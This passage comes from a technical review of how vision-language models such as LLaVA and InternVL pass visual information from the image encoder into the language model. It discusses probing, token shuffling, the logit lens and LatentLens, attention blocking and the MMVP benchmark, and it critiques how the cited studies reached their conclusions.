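| First input, with zeros | 54.5 | 67.6 | 11.7 | 76.1 |
| First input, with averages | 50.5 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 29.4 |

DeepStack's answers follow the later inputs when these conflict with the earlier ones, even though the model does almost as well without the later inputs.

The last two rows also show that ablation results can depend on the replacement value. Replacing inputs with averages suggests that DeepStack depends on its first input and that Granite Vision, a model from IBM, does not. Replacing them with zeros suggests the opposite. The LLaVA ablations used only averages. The choice should matter less there because only a small share of the tokens was replaced, but repeating the ablations with a second replacement value would be a useful check.

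### What the adapter changes

*Lost in Embeddings* (2025) measured how much adapters rearrange the encoder's output, partly by comparing an image's nearest neighbours before and after the adapter. The neighbour rankings diverged by 40–60%.

An adapter can change a vector's nearest neighbour without losing any information. For example, among the vectors A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2), A's nearest neighbour is B, at a distance of 1. If an adapter multiplies the first entry of each vector by 10, B moves to a distance of 10 from A, and C becomes the nearest neighbour at a distance of 2. Dividing the first entry by 10 would restore the original vectors exactly.

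The paper's second measure addresses the question more directly by reconstructing the encoder's patch features from the adapter's output and treating the error as lost information. The paper reports that this loss is associated with worse captions and explains some wrong answers about visual details. However, a large error doesn't necessarily mean that useful information was lost. For example, an adapter could drop the very large entries described earlier and lose almost nothing about the picture, because they hardly vary between images. Measuring the error on a probe's output, such as the object's category or colour, would separate useful information from the rest.

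### Position disappears and comes back

Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that position information fades over the encoder's layers. When they probed the adapter's output, position was readable mainly for tokens at the four corners of the grid. Inside the language model, the probes' accuracy rises quickly and peaks at about layer 12 in LLaVA-7B, layer 13 in LLaVA-13B and layer 7 in InternVL.

*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu et al.) reports peaks at about layer 14 for LLaVA-7B, layer 12 for LLaVA-13B and layer 10 for Qwen2.5-VL. The exact layer is uncertain, but both studies place LLaVA's peak between layers 12 and 14.

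The language model can recover each visual token's position in the image because it receives the tokens in a fixed order. Its attention uses rotary position embeddings, which make the attention score between two tokens depend on how far apart they are in the sequence. LLaVA's grid is always 24 tokens wide, so a token's place in the sequence determines its place in the image. Counting from zero, visual token 300 is in row 12 and column 12, because 300 = 24 × 12 + 12.

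Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that the corner tokens help the model infer where one row ends and the next begins. The probe is more accurate near the edges of the grid, which fits this idea. But a model with a fixed grid could learn the row length from training without needing the corners. Replacing the four corner tokens with averages and rerunning the probe would show whether they matter. They would probably matter more in InternVL, where the number of tiles varies.

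A token's slot also affects which object the model assigns its content to. Du and colleagues put the features of a recoloured shape into the slots of another shape in the same image. The scores for the two shapes' colours then shifted according to which shape was at that place. This agrees with Cui and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, in which changing position information made models choose the square on the wrong side.

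### Shuffling tokens and drawing boxes

If the language model gets the tokens' positions from their order, shuffling them should harm answers about where an object is more than answers about what it is. Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled either all the visual tokens or only those within the object's mask. The table lists the scores for drawing a box around the object, followed by those for naming it.

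| Tokens shuffled | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 / 58.1 | 47.0 / 65.3 | 72.6 / 83.3 |
| All | 1.9 / 62.4 | 0.3 / 67.0 | 4.7 / 81.2 |
| Only the object's | 35.3 / 58.4 | 45.2 / 65.2 | 37.7 / 83.2 |

Shuffling all the patch tokens makes it almost impossible for the language model to draw a box around an object but doesn't impair naming, and LLaVA names slightly more objects. The language model can therefore name an object without receiving its parts in the right arrangement. Arrangement may still matter for recognition, because the encoder processed the picture before the shuffle. Shuffling the pixel patches before they enter CLIP would be a much harder test.

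Schaumlöffel and colleagues explain the result in the third row with a hypothesis they call containerization. They propose that the object's tokens together mark out a region, and that the model draws its box around that region regardless of the order of the tokens inside it.

To test this further, they made objects artificially larger by copying random tokens from inside the object over the one or two layers of background tokens around it. An eye might then appear below a mouth. The predicted boxes also grew, and they best fitted the true box when it was enlarged by the same number of layers. A predicted box therefore depends on where the object-like tokens are, even if they form no sensible picture.

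Shuffling the object's tokens lowers LLaVA's localization score only slightly, but it cuts InternVL's by almost half, from 72.6 to 37.7. The paper summarises the result as only a slight drop, which is not accurate for InternVL.

The score averages success over three overlap thresholds, which may explain some of the difference. A model whose boxes always passed the first threshold and never the second would score 33.3, close to LLaVA-7B's 35.3. Always passing the first two would give 66.7, so some of InternVL's boxes must pass the strictest threshold for it to score 72.6. Perhaps a cluster of object tokens is enough for a rough box, while a precise box also depends on which tokens lie at the object's edge. If so, LLaVA would lose little precision from the shuffle because it had little to begin with. The shuffle may also have moved tokens between InternVL's small image and its tiles. Reporting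 results for each threshold separately would help distinguish these explanations.

The results also don't show whether a "container" is specific to one object, because the researchers kept only images with a single object of the queried category. On these images, a model that drew a box around every dog-like token would produce the same results as one that grouped the tokens of one particular dog. Adding copied tokens between two dogs, then asking for the dog on the left, would distinguish these two models.

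### Reading visual tokens as words

The logit lens, which Joseph applied to an image classifier, also works inside a language model, where the output matrix covers words instead of image categories, so each visual token gets a word. Neo and colleagues applied it to LLaVA-1.5 on 170 COCO images with fairly large objects. At the best layer for each image, on average layer 25.7 out of 33, the lens gave the correct class name at 23.7% of the object's positions. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was 6.5% on 253 images.

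Choosing the best layer separately for each image raises these figures, but counting only the class name lowers them. Tokens on a patterned sweater, for example, gave "diam" (the start of "diamond") and "cross", which describe the pattern correctly but don't name the sweater. In another image, the lens returned the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean. The percentages cover only the object's own positions, so without the rate for the background, we can't tell how well the lens locates the object.

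Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, argue that the logit lens underestimates what visual tokens contain because it compares them with the wrong vectors. A word's entry in the output matrix is the same in every sentence, while the state of a word inside the model depends on its context. Their method works as follows:

1. Run about three million image captions through the language model, and store the states of their words at eight layers.
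2. Take the state of a visual token at any layer, and find the five stored states with the highest cosine similarity.
3. Use the matching words, with their captions, as the description of the token.

For a patch of a church tower, the closest match was the word "clocks" in a caption about a large tower with clocks.

Krojer and colleagues scored the descriptions by showing GPT-5 the image with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours. They counted a token as interpretable if at least one of its five words fitted. GPT-5's judgements agreed substantially with people's on 1,020 examples (Cohen's kappa of 0.68). Across 15 models and all the layers tested, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with comparison to the model's input word vectors, and 24% with the logit lens. In LLaVA-1.5, LatentLens averaged between 55% and 62%.

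The 68% can include tokens that don't describe their own patch, because a word also counted if it described something elsewhere in the image, and the box shown to GPT-5 covered nine patches. Each token also had five chances to match. Scoring the same words against a different patch of the same image would show how many matches are specific to the token's position.

The comparison between lenses is still informative because the same judge rated all three. LatentLens found a majority of visual tokens interpretable at every layer, including the input, in almost all of the models trained for the study. The logit lens found few interpretable tokens in early layers and many more in late ones. Much of this rise therefore comes from the tokens moving closer to the output format, as with the rising probe curves discussed earlier, rather than from the language model gradually turning them into words.

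When visual tokens entered the language model, they most resembled the states of words in its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16, rather than the vectors that represent words at the input. In nine of the models, Krojer and colleagues trained only the adapter and left the language model frozen. Three of those nine used DINOv2, which is trained without text, and their tokens were about as interpretable as the others. These results help explain why a small adapter is enough to connect an encoder to a language model. The researchers didn't test whether the descriptions affect the model's answers.

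### When the answer takes up the object

Attention blocking tests which connections the language model uses. The experimenter keeps all the tokens but, in chosen layers, sets the attention weights between two groups of them to zero, so one group can't take in information from the other.

Neo and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 questions such as "What is on the bed?" and blocked attention only from the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. The table shows performance relative to the intact model, where 1 means no drop.

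| Layers blocked | Object's tokens | Object and one ring | All other visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 5–14 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 11–20 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 15–24 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 21–31 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| All | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

They conclude that the model takes object information from the object's tokens in the middle to late layers. With 100 questions, the difference between 0.88 and 0.93 is about five answers, so the exact range of layers is uncertain.

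Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked four layers at a time. In LLaVA, performance fell most when they blocked early to middle layers, and blocking later ones made little difference. In InternVL, the middle to late layers mattered most.

The two studies blocked different connections, which probably explains the disagreement about LLaVA. Neo and colleagues cut off only the last token, so the question's tokens could still attend to the object in early layers and pass the information on. Schaumlöffel and colleagues cut off every token after the image, including the question. The results are consistent if the question's tokens take up much of the object information first, and the last token collects it later from them and from the image. The bottom row of the table supports this. Even when the last token could never attend to the object or its ring, performance stayed at 67% of normal, so much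 of the information must have reached it through other tokens.

That route could also run through other visual tokens, since later ones can attend to earlier ones and neither study blocked this. Neo and colleagues tested one version of this idea, in which the last row of visual tokens collects a summary of the image. Blocking attention from that row to the rest of the image had no effect. Liu and colleagues found that localization in LLaVA-13B fell almost to zero when they blocked attention from all tokens after the image to the object's tokens at every layer. Other visual tokens therefore can't replace the object's tokens when the model has to draw a box.

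To find the attention heads involved, Schaumlöffel and colleagues used 50 photographs and versions with the object painted out. They copied one head's output on the prompt's tokens from the original run into the run without the object. If $P$ is the model's perplexity on the correct answer, which is lower when the answer is more probable, the head's score is

$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{removed}} - P_{\text{copied}}}{P_{\text{removed}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

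A head that restores the answer completely scores 1. Nearly all heads scored close to zero, and the important ones were mostly in layers 11–16 of LLaVA and 16–22 of InternVL.

In LLaVA-7B, the top 50 heads for naming objects and the top 50 for drawing boxes have 20 heads in common. The model has 1,024 heads, so two unrelated lists of 50 would share only two or three. This overlap suggests that the two tasks share much of their processing, although Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the heads as largely distinct because only two of the top ten in LLaVA appear on both lists. Consistent with shared processing, switching off the heads most important for naming also made the boxes worse. Schaumlöffel and colleagues take this as evidence that the model identifies an object before locating it.

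The language model may use the outlier tokens it receives from the encoder. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) argues that these tokens are crucial, although most earlier work treated them as a fault to correct. But when Jiang and colleagues kept a CLIP encoder's outliers from the language model, the average benchmark score stayed the same. This result could be consistent with the paper's claim if the model uses the outliers when it has them and relies on other tokens when it doesn't. DeepStack's answers are similarly influenced by inputs that it can do without.

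### Lost in the encoder or left unused

When a vision-language model gets a visual detail wrong, the encoder may have failed to pass it on, or the language model may have failed to use it. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) argued influentially that the encoder was at fault. Its benchmark, MMVP, uses pairs of images whose CLIP vectors are nearly the same but whose DINOv2 vectors clearly differ. Each pair has a question about the difference between the images, and a model scores only if it answers correctly for both. Every model tested, including GPT-4V, did poorly.

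However, the selection used CLIP's summary of the whole image, while LLaVA receives patch tokens. Li and colleagues, who compared CLIP and LLaVA on telling left from right (see above), also converted MMVP into a matching task. All the models below use the same frozen CLIP encoder.

| Model | Pairs solved |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 14.0% |
| Phi-3-V | 30.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.0% |
| LLaMA-3-V | 50.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% |

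CLIP does worse than guessing partly because the benchmark consists of pairs that CLIP confuses. The gap between LLaVA-1.5 and LLaMA-3-V is more informative because their encoders have identical weights, so at least some of LLaVA's errors must come from the later stages. The encoder could still be losing the information needed to distinguish the other half of the pairs, which LLaMA-3-V also fails.

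Li and colleagues then used the left/right pairs to look for what CLIP's own comparison with text lacks. CLIP had solved 1.9% of these pairs, and further training on LLaVA's data didn't raise this score. Using patch tokens raised it to 9.7%, and adding position embeddings raised it to 22.3%, which is still below chance.

A much larger improvement came from turning LLaVA into a CLIP-like model, which condenses the image into one vector and compares it with the caption's vector. This model solved 95.1% of pairs when its prompt included the question while it processed the image, and none when the prompt left the question out. One vector can therefore hold the relation between two objects if the model receives the question before condensing the image, but CLIP receives no question.

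Covert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Locality Alignment Improves Vision-Language Models*, put more of the blame on the encoder. They suspect that encoders trained on whole images don't record well enough what is at each place, and they retrain them to do so. Their method, MaskEmbed, hides random patches from a frozen copy of the encoder and records its output. The encoder being trained receives the full image. The method then deletes its tokens for the same patches, and a small decoder has to predict the frozen copy's output from the remaining tokens:

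$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,m}\left\lVert h_\phi\big(m(g_\theta(x))\big) - f\big(m(x)\big)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the frozen copy, $g_\theta$ the encoder in training, $h_\phi$ the decoder and $m$ the mask. A token that held information about a deleted neighbour would make the prediction worse, because the frozen copy's input does not include that neighbour. The training therefore pushes each token to represent its own patch. It uses no labels and needs less than 1% of the computation used to train CLIP.

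*Locality Alignment Improves Vision-Language Models* reports that probes on single patches identified the patches' contents better after the vision encoders were retrained. The gains were particularly large for the 336-pixel CLIP encoder, and all but the smallest of the ImageNet-trained models improved. Vision-language models built on the retrained encoders also got better at locating objects, counting and answering questions about relations.

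These gains show that the form of CLIP's tokens limits the models that use them, but not that the original tokens lacked the information. All the supervision came from CLIP itself, so the network could already produce that information, at least when run on masked images. Some of it may have been in the original tokens in a form that the language model couldn't easily use. The findings of Covert and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because better tokens and better use of the tokens can both help.

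Researchers are paying more attention to the language model's share of the errors. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research suggesting that failures on basic shapes and simple visual arithmetic may begin in the language model even when the encoder's output is adequate. Li and colleagues changed only how LLaVA-1.5's output words are selected, giving the image more influence, which improved performance by 6%, about as much as adding tokens from a second encoder.

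The way a question is asked can make visual information look lost when it isn't. Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA-7B on spatial relations with multiple-choice questions, and it scored 24.8%, no better than guessing among the four options. On the same benchmark, Li and colleagues also gave the model four options, but they asked about each caption separately and compared the probabilities of "Yes". It scored 69.9% and 65.4% on the two sets of photographs. Liu and colleagues used a slightly different selection of images, but that can't account for a gap of 40 points. The information about the relation therefore reached the language model, but the model failed to use it when answering multiple-choice questions.

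We could find where a detail is lost by training the same kind of probe on the encoder's layer 23, the adapter's output and a middle layer of the language model, using images for which the model answers wrongly. If the first probe fails but one on an earlier encoder layer succeeds, the encoder has lost the detail or made it harder to read. If the second probe is less accurate than the first, the adapter is the likely cause. If all the probes succeed, the information is there and the language model isn't using it. We should then ask the question in a different way before concluding that the model can't answer it.
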